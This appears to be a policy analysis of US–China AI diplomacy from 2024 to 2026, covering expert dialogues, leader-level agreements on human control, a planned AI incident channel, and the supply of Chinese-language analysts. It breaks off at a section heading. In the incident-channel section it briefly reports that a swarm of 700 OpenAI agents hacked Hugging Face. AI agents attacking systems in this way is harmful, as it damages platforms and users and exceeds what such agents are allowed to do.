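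Kahl came close to claiming this at the webinar two months later. He said human control of nuclear launch decisions was one of the areas of agreement to emerge from the dialogue, and that its members were proud the two presidents had endorsed the principle. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation supports the dialogue, went further and said the progress came from the publication of the glossary.

The dates don't support Forrest's version very well. Brookings published the glossary only 11 weeks before the Lima meeting, and the experts had agreed on the principle long before that. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, from 5 April 2024, already reports a common understanding that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Forrest may have been making a different claim about the years of work on definitions, which could have made agreement easier.

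Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the official talks in Geneva in May 2024 with producing the agreement later that year. The experts had already announced the idea in the April article, so they didn't get it from Geneva, but the article doesn't show that the governments got it from them.

Other explanations are possible. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Beijing in late August, and according to the Chinese account of their talks, cited in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, a second official round on AI was to follow. Officials therefore had another chance to discuss AI between Geneva and Lima. The agreement also came after months of reported Chinese resistance to any talks on nuclear arms, and a month after the US issued a national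 security memorandum on AI, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

Sun Chenghao, a member of the Tsinghua team, also puts the official talks first. His account in the collection by Xiao and colleagues goes straight from the Geneva meeting to the Lima statement, and he describes unofficial dialogue as a "supplementary channel" that can build consensus among experts and eventually support official talks. He had every reason to claim credit for his own project, but a Chinese scholar may also find it wiser to credit his president, so his account counts only slightly against Brookings.

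The evidence that would decide the question is mostly in Beijing. The American government seems to have needed little persuading, so the answer depends on why China changed its mind about making the statement. It would help to know whether Chinese participants sent a report on the nuclear principle to the foreign ministry or the military before May 2024, and whether officials there used it. It would also help to know whether the Chinese delegation in Geneva rejected the idea, accepted it or said it had no instructions. An internal draft from before Geneva with the experts' wording would make a strong case for Brookings. If Chinese officials first considered the idea when Americans raised it in Geneva or in August, the official channel would deserve most of the credit.

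Both channels may have contributed. The experts could have learned that the principle was acceptable to well-connected people on both sides, and officials with the authority to act could then have turned it into a statement. On the public evidence, the experts identified a possible agreement early and correctly. It is unknown whether Biden and Xi would have reached it anyway.

The agreement is also only a statement of principle, with no means of verification. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, argues that human control over the decision to launch leaves a harder problem unsolved. Militaries are building AI into many parts of the systems that inform that decision, so a human who formally decides may rely on a faulty warning from a machine. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to look for red lines that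 both can accept.

### Fifteen years of nuclear dialogue

An older series of meetings helps to show what trust between experts can achieve on its own. From 2004 to 2019, Americans and Chinese met 22 times for Track 1.5 talks on nuclear weapons, half the time in Beijing and half in Hawaii. *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020), a collection from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, assesses the talks with contributions from both sides.

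The meetings had more official participation than the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. The Beijing series grew from fewer than 30 people to more than 80, including Chinese generals, weapons scientists and, from 2009, members of the force that operates China's nuclear missiles. Participants spent the first years largely on explaining policies and clarifying vocabulary. For instance, Americans used "strategic stability" to mean that neither side had an incentive to strike first or build more weapons, while the Chinese used it to mean a more general balance of military power.

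Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, writes that seeing almost the same people twice a year helped build "personal trust and professional credibility". The American team eventually stopped questioning whether China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first was genuine, though it still doubted that the policy would hold in extreme circumstances. In 2008, the Chinese experts argued in front of their guests about whether China should keep the policy, which people don't usually do around foreigners they distrust.

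Preparation mattered as well as trust. During the most productive years, the American sponsors commissioned research between meetings so participants could bring new ideas to the next one. Roberts thinks the dialogue later lost momentum partly because that work stopped. Participants also had to revisit old topics whenever new people joined. A group with excellent relationships can therefore run out of things to say, and research on Chinese sources is one way to prevent this.

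Understanding the other side's experts did not guarantee understanding its future policy. The Chinese participants had explained that their country would improve the quality of its nuclear forces and avoid large increases in number. By 2020, the build-up was accelerating, and Roberts questioned whether that reasoning still guided Chinese planning. He found that a gap sometimes exists between experts and decision-makers in China, as in the United States. This seriously limits Sheehan's idea that conversation reveals how well the other side understands a risk, because it may reveal what the participants understand, but they may not be the ones making decisions.

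The dialogue's main disappointment was that it never led to regular official talks on nuclear weapons, which Washington increasingly wanted. The Obama administration invited China to hold official talks on strategic stability. China's experts apparently agreed unanimously that Beijing should accept, but the Communist Party rejected their advice. The US agency that had paid about $5 million for the dialogue ended its support in 2019, partly because it didn't want China to treat unofficial talks as a permanent substitute for official ones. Fewer senior Chinese officers were attending by then. Yao reports that American border officials had harassed several Chinese participants at airports, which made others less eager to come.

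Roberts still judges the dialogue a success, because it corrected misperceptions and trained a new generation of experts on a modest budget. His Chinese colleagues argued similarly that an unrealistic American hope for official talks had hindered a useful unofficial exchange. As participants, they all had reason to defend the dialogue, but Roberts also lists its failures plainly, which makes his favourable verdict easier to believe.

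The two sides had disagreed early on about how confidence develops. The Americans argued that working-level cooperation creates confidence that gradually reaches senior leaders, a view close to RAND's. The Chinese answered that confidence has to start with the leaders and that cooperation without it can backfire. They cited exchanges between the two countries' nuclear laboratories in the 1990s, which ended when a US congressional committee accused China of spying.

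The later history of the nuclear dialogue mostly supports the Chinese view. Its members had met for years, knew each other well and shared a vocabulary, but this didn't produce official talks that the Chinese leadership didn't want. The Brookings–Tsinghua group met fewer times, and neither side has named a serving official who took part. Yet official AI talks began within five years of its first round, after Biden and Xi had agreed to hold them. Two cases can't prove much, and China had special reasons to avoid discussing an arsenal far smaller than America's. RAND may also be right that relationships make cooperation easier once leaders decide to pursue it.

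Like Beijing, Washington ignored its experts. Year after year, the Chinese participants asked whether Washington accepted that each country could destroy the other, and explained why American assurances about missile defence didn't convince them. Roberts writes that US policy failed to adapt to what the Americans learned in these meetings.

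## Government talks: mandate, preparation and political timing

Experts in an unofficial dialogue can agree on a principle, but only officials with a mandate can commit a government to it. American and Chinese officials have discussed AI at several meetings since 2024, with uneven results.

| Meeting | American lead | Chinese lead | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | National Security Council and State Department officials | Foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania | No agreement |
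| Lima, November 2024 | Joe Biden | Xi Jinping | Statement on human control over nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Donald Trump | Xi Jinping | Plan to start a dialogue |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | Scott Bessent, treasury secretary | He Lifeng, vice premier | American proposal for an incident notification system |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Donald Trump | Xi Jinping | Dialogue and incident channel agreed |
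| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Donald Trump | Xi Jinping | Humans to stay involved in military decisions, according to Bessent |

Governments bring interpreters to such meetings, and language doesn't seem to have decided any of these results. The effects of distrust, missing authority, poor preparation and bad timing are harder to judge.

### Geneva and the two years after it

Ryan Hass of Brookings called the Geneva meeting "shambolic". The Asia Society finds that the meeting's main weakness was that generalist diplomats and White House staff ran it, and neither delegation came from an institution that could both judge advanced models and decide what to do about them.

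On this account, a weak mandate and poor preparation hampered the Geneva talks. Distrust between the governments can't fully explain the talks' problems, because it was just as strong six months later, when Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons.

The planned second round never took place. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, the channel lapsed, along with the State Department post that had helped run it. The Asia Society again blames mainly the staffing, which is only partly convincing, because a new president can drop a well-staffed channel too, and the second round had already not happened under Biden.

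Unofficial contacts continued throughout. Kimmel cites Concordia AI's count of 12 Track II dialogues between China and the West. The two governments held no dedicated talks on AI for more than two years, even though there were people who spoke both languages and experts who knew each other. This gap is some of the best evidence for the third view, that neither language nor access is the main problem. The unofficial meetings may still have prepared ideas that officials used later.

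### From Beijing to Washington

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 restarted the official track. The leaders authorised their officials to talk but did not specify the topics. Fudan University (2026) credited the summit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". But the Asia Society points out that Beijing announced the new dialogue as a formal outcome, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* collects the views of specialists, who were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

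Differences in rank can prevent a meeting even when both officials are present. On the same visit, Pete Hegseth, the first American defence secretary to accompany a president to China, was seen talking to the Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, at the state banquet, but they don't appear to have met separately. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* suggests that this was because Washington has long avoided treating the Chinese defence minister as its secretary's proper counterpart.

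The trade talks show what more preparation can look like. After the May summit, the US government asked the public to comment on a planned US–China "Board of Trade", including which tariffs to change. Kimmel urged it to do the same for AI, by asking companies and researchers which safety efforts would suffer without the other government's involvement and what early warning signs to look for. By late September the trade teams had an arrangement to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, while the AI talks had produced a dialogue and a channel with few details. The comparison is suggestive because the leaders and the level of distrust were the same, but trade officials had years of practice and a subject much easier to quantify. Even so, they hadn't finalised the tariff cuts by late November.

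Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, four days before Trump received Xi at the White House. Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, notes that China's state news agency reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that this was the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, then in its eighth round.

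These talks partly support the access view. Bessent and He already had a working relationship and a regular reason to meet, so they could add AI to an existing agenda. But that relationship came from their offices, and a nonprofit could hardly have created it. Using this channel also made economic officials responsible for the AI talks. The Asia Society observes that the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI and that Bessent's small staff would struggle to coordinate the other agencies.

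The timing looked poor. On 8 September, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. Beijing called the accusation groundless. In *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that one of Xi's main requests that week was looser controls on chip exports, but that negotiators kept the subject out of the AI talks. Matt Sheehan recommends this separation.

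Trump seemed to oppose new AI rules. On the morning of 24 September he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and called for keeping AI under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, saw a gap between the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy. Someone relying on Trump's posts would probably have expected the summit to achieve nothing on AI.

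The two governments reached an agreement. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The agreement is thin, since it doesn't limit what either country may build, require anyone to test a model or define an incident. But it goes further than the May announcement, because both governments published it.

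The two governments published their agreement in slightly different words, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions. The Chinese version refers to an "AI Dialogue" and the American one to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", since the Trump administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese foreign ministry kept "AI" in its own list. AI safety researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human, so a Chinese expert who learned the word from them could think Washington only wants to discuss such systems. An adviser who reads only Chinese policy documents might miss this ambiguity, because it comes from the American term.

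Mandate best explains the September result. Bessent could make the proposal because Trump had put him in charge of the talks, and Xi could accept it within a week. Trust between the governments was no higher than in the spring. Preparation probably explains why the text was so short.

### Channels that nobody answered

An incident channel is useful only if someone answers it. Earlier channels between the two countries have a discouraging record, and Kimmel describes several ways they failed.

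China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. The officials who had run the talks still had their counterparts' contact details, and the interpreters were still employed, but Beijing had withdrawn permission to talk. It did so even on climate change, where the two countries have an obvious shared interest, which weakens the case that shared danger will protect talks on AI.

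After a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in early 2023, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link. The two militaries had set up the line for such crises, but the Chinese side did not connect the call. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a similar failure in 1999, when American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

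Unanswered calls on the hotlines between the two countries attract more attention than routine ones, so a few famous failures are a poor guide to whether the hotlines work or how often they are used. The failures do show that a working line and a shared language aren't enough. A Chinese officer who answers in a crisis needs permission to speak, and may stay silent rather than risk saying the wrong thing before the leadership has decided on a position.

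Better preparation could reduce that problem. Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua researcher who takes part in the dialogue with Brookings, told Lim and Kok that the two sides should name contacts, agree on how to classify incidents and write emergency procedures. He thinks this system doesn't require strategic trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group was also pleased with the New York talks, but he expected substance "only after mutual trust is built". They may disagree because Sun had in mind warnings, which can be useful even from someone you distrust, while Chen was also thinking about subjects such as AI weapons and the copying of models.

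The classification matters because an AI incident can be hard to recognise. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If a similar swarm attacked a Chinese company, OpenAI might be the first to know. It would have to tell the American government, and someone there would have to decide whether the attack was serious enough to report. All of this would have to happen before the Chinese concluded that Washington had ordered the attack. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore quoted by Lim and Kok, says private companies are a key element missing from the plan. He also asks whether the two governments would use the system effectively.

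Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If the two governments have privately settled these points, the channel may be better prepared than it looks.

Agreements can also fail because nobody can tell whether a party has broken them. During Xi's state visit in 2015, both governments promised not to conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls the promise short-lived and unenforceable, because it depended on a government's intent and neither side trusted the other to judge intent. An AI agreement that bans "malicious" incidents would have the same weakness. An agreement that requires a report whenever a model takes specified actions would be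 easier to check, at least for incidents that leave traces outside the company.

### The Shenzhen understanding

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he wanted the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Six days later, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent.

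Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November despite new technology restrictions. Their meeting was a fairly direct test of advice from Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who had asked both governments to avoid such restrictions just before they meet. If Bessent is right, the restrictions didn't prevent an agreement on military AI either. China may still have offered less than it would have without them.

The evidence for that agreement is Bessent's own account, which he gave on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without human involvement. The first commitment would cover a drone's choice of target and a computer's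 choice of supply route, while the last might cover only the order to begin an attack.

The word "involved" is also vague. It could describe a general who approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute. When the Brookings and Tsinghua teams compared their terms, the Chinese experts had no official definition of meaningful human control to offer. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports an intention to draw up a further plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability".

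If both governments confirm Bessent's broad version, that version would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders had the authority to agree to it, and Bessent's interview doesn't suggest that they needed much trust. In the interview, he also called some Chinese models "dangerous" and said American companies had to keep their lead. The preparatory work that would have settled the wording seems to be missing. People who know both languages and both militaries' terms could help with that if officials ask them before the leaders meet.

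It is unclear whether the dialogue scheduled for November was also held separately, or who led it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The gap between expertise and authority

The Asia Society's analysis, written before the September talks, is about what happens after leaders agree. Managing the risks of advanced AI with a rival requires a government to test models, judge threats to national security, weigh the effects on industry, conduct diplomacy and get decisions from its leaders. Each government divides these tasks among many bodies.

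On the American side, the Asia Society finds many partial owners.

| Body | What it could bring to talks | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | The president's authority to lead the trade talks from which the dialogue grew | Small staff, little history in AI |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The government's largest group of experts on testing advanced models | Can't license models or control their release |
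| National Security Agency | Technical skill and great bureaucratic weight | As an intelligence agency, an unlikely participant in early talks |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Coordination of cyber policy | AI risk is wider than cybersecurity |
| Energy Department and its nuclear security agency | Classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers since April 2024 | Sits outside the government's cyber-centred process |
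| State Department's arms control bureau | Experience with deterrence and escalation | Arms control may not suit commercial products |

CAISI's position has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations for a time. A Chinese institute looking for a steady American counterpart would have found it hard to choose one.

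An executive order from June 2026 begins to connect testing with security authority. Companies may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, so that agencies can measure its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The benchmark is secret because its thresholds could reveal what American cyber forces can do. This complicates Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods with China, because the government has the most reason to hide its newest tests.

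China's problem is similar. The commerce ministry can negotiate but, like the foreign ministry, can't bring the security, military and planning bodies into line. Several institutes can test models, but they don't seem to have the close access to AI companies that CAISI has built up, or ways to run classified tests with the security services. The framework published in 2025 by two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration grades risks and covers the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, so the Asia Society suggests using it as a reference document for talks.

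The two sides could easily misunderstand each other on testing. Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess the safety of a system without access to it, which in Washington can sound like a request for American technology. American companies look to Beijing like part of the national security state because they work closely with the government. Knowing the language would help a negotiator explain these suspicions, but both have some basis in fact.

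The Asia Society expects progress to take at least a year or two and to start with narrow subjects. It thinks chemical, biological and nuclear misuse may be the most promising. Cyberattacks are more delicate because each country suspects the other of carrying them out. The American tests for nuclear misuse took place in a top-secret environment, but the method for building the resulting safeguards is reaching other AI developers through an industry group. Washington might be able to share some methods with Beijing in the same way, though it would have to decide that the benefit outweighed the help to a rival.

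The record fits this argument, but it also fits two other explanations. The Asia Society predicted that leaders' endorsement without capable institutions would produce "a channel rather than a process". A channel emerged in September, but with no public plan for using it. Distrust alone would lead to the same result. So would a more cynical explanation that Kimmel mentions, that both governments may want to talk and do nothing. A dialogue gives them something to announce after a difficult summit, makes them look responsible and can delay binding rules. A government with that aim has little reason to build a better institution.

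It should become easier to tell which explanation is right as the dialogue continues. If the two sides keep meeting but delegates can't answer technical questions or commit their own agencies, the Asia Society's account would look right. If qualified people attend and still refuse to discuss anything beyond prepared statements, distrust or lack of interest is the more likely cause. If the talks stop after a crisis over Taiwan, political timing mattered more than either. Political will may also lead to new institutions, as it did with CnAISDA, and the Asia Society hopes that official talks will push China to give a few CnAISDA members real power to test models.

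Some of the gap could be closed without a new institution if officials used the limited access they already have. According to the Asia Society, American officials, including those from CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at international meetings that both attended. The obstacle may have been a lack of permission, a fear of looking soft on China or other priorities. More Chinese speakers at CAISI would make such conversations easier, but someone senior would first have to want the conversations to happen.

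Talks can also be worth holding even if they produce no agreement. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), former officials argue that talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. If they are right, it makes sense to send people who know Chinese AI well, even when those people have no authority to negotiate, because they will notice more.

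### What practitioners expected

Kimmel published his survey of thirteen practitioners shortly before the September summit. Seven were former officials who had taken part in dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six came from AI safety or Track II work. They scored twelve topics from 1 to 5, first on feasibility (the chance that a government dialogue would make meaningful progress) and then on value (how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

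The former officials and the AI safety group broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the AI safety group was more hopeful and thought the topics more urgent. The former officials rated two topics above 50% for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached some agreement. The other was using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software, which both countries rely on.

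When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four subjects ranked highest: the use of AI to make chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons, biosecurity controls on models, dangers from non-state groups, and nuclear risk. Only nuclear risk was also on the former officials' short list. The other three must have ranked highly because of their value scores or the second group's optimism. A negotiator who wants an early success might therefore choose different subjects from one who wants to reduce the most risk.

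The survey is weak evidence, partly because its respondents came from Kimmel's own network and may share his outlook. In a group of seven, one person changing a score from 2 to 4 raises the average by almost 0.3 points, which could move a topic past the halfway mark. Differences between individual topics are therefore nearly meaningless. The gap between the groups is more believable because it appeared on almost every topic, but it could reflect the respondents' backgrounds as much as their knowledge. People who organise unofficial dialogues have reasons to believe in them, and former diplomats may remember the talks that collapsed.

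The former officials' pessimism still deserves attention, since they had watched channels fail for reasons unrelated to the subject under discussion. Kimmel's scale covered such failures by including the many ways US–China talks go wrong. The AI safety group may have been judging whether experts could agree, which is an easier question. If so, some of the disagreement comes from experience with different kinds of meeting. Scientists who find a topic easy to discuss in a Track II dialogue could be right about the topic but wrong to expect governments to discuss it as easily.

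## Whether more Chinese-language analysts would change outcomes

A Chinese-language analyst could affect how governments handle AI risk by correcting a Western policymaker's belief, preparing a delegation, warning early of a change in Chinese policy, or, after about ten years in the field, becoming someone officials trust. There are few documented cases of such work changing a decision. Citations of it are much easier to find, but people often cite research to support a conclusion they had already reached.

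### Correcting a policymaker's belief

The clearest case of outside analysts changing American policy on Chinese AI is the export controls of 7 October 2022, which restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reconstructs the decision from interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown centre that also translates Chinese documents, had argued for tighter controls, as had the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up. By 2021 several of these people worked in the White House, including Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Jason Matheny from CSET and Chris McGuire from the commission. They turned their ideas into a plan, which Joe Biden had approved by early 2022.

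Reading Chinese seems to have played little part. As McGuire tells it, the analysts realised that the United States had a chokepoint in the chip supply chain, and Trump's first administration had shown that American law allowed the government to use it. They didn't need Chinese documents to see either point. The analysts then took government jobs and had the national security adviser's backing. Without them, the Biden administration would probably still have tightened controls on chipmaking equipment, since its predecessor had already restricted the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC. It is harder to say whether it would also have banned sales of AI chips. The second Trump administration loosened the policy in August 2025, when it let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again in return for 15% of the proceeds.

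CSET's *Silicon Twist* is a better example of work that needed Chinese sources. CSET reviewed 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. It found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all of them American-designed. But the study came out in June 2022, months after Biden had approved the controls, so at most it helped officials justify or refine them.

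Congress still uses evidence from Chinese records. In January 2026 the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) asked the commerce secretary to rigorously enforce a new rule on sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. His letter cited an October 2025 Jamestown Foundation report, which used Chinese military procurement records to show that the armed forces were adopting DeepSeek's models. However, the committee had published its own hostile report on DeepSeek six months before the Jamestown report, so the records supported a position it already held, and the letter does not show that they changed a decision.

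Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* also uses procurement documents as evidence. In all three examples, the Chinese sources point to a threat. A finding that makes China look less threatening may have less influence in Washington. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, says in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that people in Washington can get anything done if they "attach the word China" to it.

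*Transformer* does describe one official who rejected an exaggerated claim. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". This would be strong evidence for hiring more Chinese-language analysts if a reader of Chinese had helped that official, but the article doesn't explain how the official reached the conclusion.

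### Preparing a delegation

The best case for preparation comes from outside AI. An American diplomat settled cybersecurity documents with Chinese officials in a single night, working in Chinese. Without that skill, the diplomat could probably still have agreed on a text through an interpreter and another meeting, though perhaps a worse one. But the diplomat already had permission to negotiate, so the example offers little evidence about what language skill would do for an analyst who sends a memo from outside.

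The research that American sponsors commissioned for the long-running nuclear dialogue with China is closer to such a memo. It improved the discussions, but nobody has traced a government decision to it.

For the AI talks of September 2026, the nearest equivalent is Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Its 10 September issue covered signals ahead of the talks, and its 23 September issue, published the day the summit opened, explained what the third version of China's AI safety framework meant for the summit. A negotiator who had prepared from the 2025 version could have asked China for something it had just adopted. It is unknown whether anyone on the American delegation read either issue. The US government also has its own staff who read Chinese, so its negotiators might have been informed without the newsletter.

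### Warning early

The Western press eventually covers major Chinese rules, so an early warning only provides extra time, which helps only people who can use it.

Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report on AI agents in which TC260, the Chinese standards group, proposes eight new standards and prioritizes six of them for the next one or two years. Concordia's analysts predict that a basic security framework will probably come first. A Western standards body could use this forecast to contact the drafters while the text was still open to change. Without the forecast, it might first hear of the standard when TC260 published a draft, and would then have less time to comment.

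Concordia also says that it anticipated how regulators would soften one Chinese rule. One correct forecast is weak evidence without a list of the forecasts Concordia got wrong. There seems to be no documented case of a Western government or company changing an AI safety decision because an analyst spotted a Chinese policy early. Such cases could exist without a public record, since a company that quietly adjusts its plans has no reason to announce who warned it.

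### Becoming trusted over ten years

Matthew Pottinger is an example of how long this route can take. According to 80,000 Hours, he was a journalist in Beijing from 1998 to 2005 and became deputy national security adviser in September 2019, 14 years later. In that post he had real influence over American policy on China. But the trust he had earned was in Washington, and RAND analysts later disputed his reading of Xi Jinping. Without him, someone else would have held the post, and it is hard to know whether that person would have read Chinese or what policies they would have preferred.

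Matt Sheehan's career is closer to what AI safety funders have in mind. AI Proem's *Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies* notes that he lived and worked in China from 2010 to 2016 and speaks Mandarin. A decade later, he is one of the most cited Western analysts of Chinese AI policy. He and a colleague at the Carnegie Endowment write that officials in Washington often ask them who is winning the AI race. This shows that officials consult him, but not that his answers have changed their decisions.

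Both men succeeded, but for each of them there must be many former Beijing residents whom no official has ever consulted. Analysts can also lose access. In March 2021, China sanctioned the Berlin think tank MERICS and other European institutions and individuals, barring them from travelling to China or doing business there. If the most important decisions about AI come in the next few years, a student who starts learning Chinese now will be too late for them.

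### Too many applicants and too few experts

The job market seems at first to contradict the claim that people who know China are scarce. *Policy*, a career guide from Jordan Schneider's newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, says there are more candidates than policy analysis jobs. It warns that even people with proven expertise in Chinese technology will struggle to find work. Graduates may have to intern in Washington for $15 to $20 an hour, without health insurance, for a long time before they get a full-time job. A reader who had just found a first job as a China policy analyst in Beijing told ChinaTalk that the supply of talent "far exceeds" demand.

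US-China Education Trust's *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026) estimates that fewer than 2,000 Americans a year now study in China, most on short undergraduate programmes, compared with 11,000 in 2019. If this continues, it expects a critical shortage of experts with experience in the country within a decade, as today's specialists retire. It also reports that many government agencies already find it harder to recruit such people. The State Department has also had trouble filling its language posts, although GAO found that the share held by underqualified officers, across all languages, fell eight percentage points between 2008 and 2016.

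Both accounts can be true because they describe different people.

| Difference | Candidates are plentiful | Employers struggle |
|---|---|---|
| Seniority | Graduates who want a first policy job | Specialists with long experience in China |
| Clearance | Think-tank posts that need none | Government posts that handle secrets |
| Technical knowledge | China generalists | People who also know AI, chips or data science |
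| Pay | People who can afford low pay for work they believe in | People whom technology or finance firms would pay far more |

Security clearance probably explains much of the gap. Students who go to China to build their expertise worry that their stay will disqualify them from government work. US-China Education Trust calls this a widespread perception and wants agencies to say clearly that study in China is not disqualifying in itself. But an earlier version of the career guide, ChinaTalk's *China Policy*, explains that recent time in China is a barrier because investigators find it very hard to verify what someone did there. People who give up on government then compete for the few posts at think tanks, so government has too few analysts while think tanks have too many applicants. Washington also encourages study in China less than it once did, since the Boren and Fulbright programmes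 remain suspended or closed for use there.

The evidence on technical knowledge is more mixed. ChinaTalk calls China generalists "a dying breed" and advises readers to add another skill, and a journalist who spent 20 years in China said that employers mostly want the other skill. CSIS's *DeepSeek* argues that the agency that enforces American export controls needs more money, more skilled staff and better technology, especially for data analysis. But it blames Congress for underfunding the agency, and ChinaTalk says that even specialists in Chinese technology struggle to find jobs. So there may be a need for this work but no money to hire people to do it.

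If a shortage of Chinese-language skills were the binding constraint, economists would expect employers to compete for people who have them and pay them more. At entry level employers do neither, so teaching more graduates to read Chinese would mostly add applicants for the same jobs. Better software has probably already increased the number of applicants per job, because in ChinaTalk's view AI translation has made intermediate Chinese less valuable to an analyst, though not fluency or deep knowledge of the context.

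China-US Focus' *America's China Expertise Gap as a Strategic Vulnerability* (2026) proposes spending $150–200 million on fellowships that would give 1,000 people a year experience in China and require them to do government or public service afterwards. It also proposes a "China track" in the civil service that would reward officials for deepening their China expertise.

The surplus also reduces how much difference one hire makes. If forty good people apply for a post, the person hired adds only the difference between their work and what the runner-up would have done. But a funder who creates a new post adds all the work done in it, minus whatever the analyst would have done elsewhere.

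### Where the figure of 100 people comes from

People who argue that this field is neglected sometimes cite an 80,000 Hours estimate that only about 100 people worldwide work full-time on improving coordination between China and the West on AI safety and governance. The estimate is for 2021, and later updates to the career review that contains it covered other subjects.

80,000 Hours reached its estimate by multiplying two guesses: that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide worked full-time on AI governance, and that fewer than 10% of them were trying to improve coordination with China. The second guess relied on an October 2021 count at two organisations, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Partnership on AI, where three of 60 staff and affiliates (5%) worked on China. Applied to 1,000 people, that share gives 50. But the 60 were not a random sample, and two Western organisations are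 a poor guide to how many people do this work in China. Even a random sample of that size would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 1% to 14%, or 10 to 140 people.

ChinaTalk's 2022 guide gave an even smaller number, "maybe only thirty" analysts of Chinese technology at think tanks and research firms, but this was an impression and covered a different group. The field has probably grown since both estimates. Neither estimate shows which skill is scarce, because the 100 would include people who organise dialogues as well as people who read documents.

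80,000 Hours infers that, other things being equal, an additional person in this career should have a large effect, but it expects the typical person to have little impact. To make a difference, a person has to be in the right place when someone makes an important decision and have the judgment to improve it. AI also has to be as consequential as it seems, and coordination has to be possible but not inevitable. Reading Chinese well helps with judgment but hardly affects the other conditions.

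### Concordia AI's reports as a test

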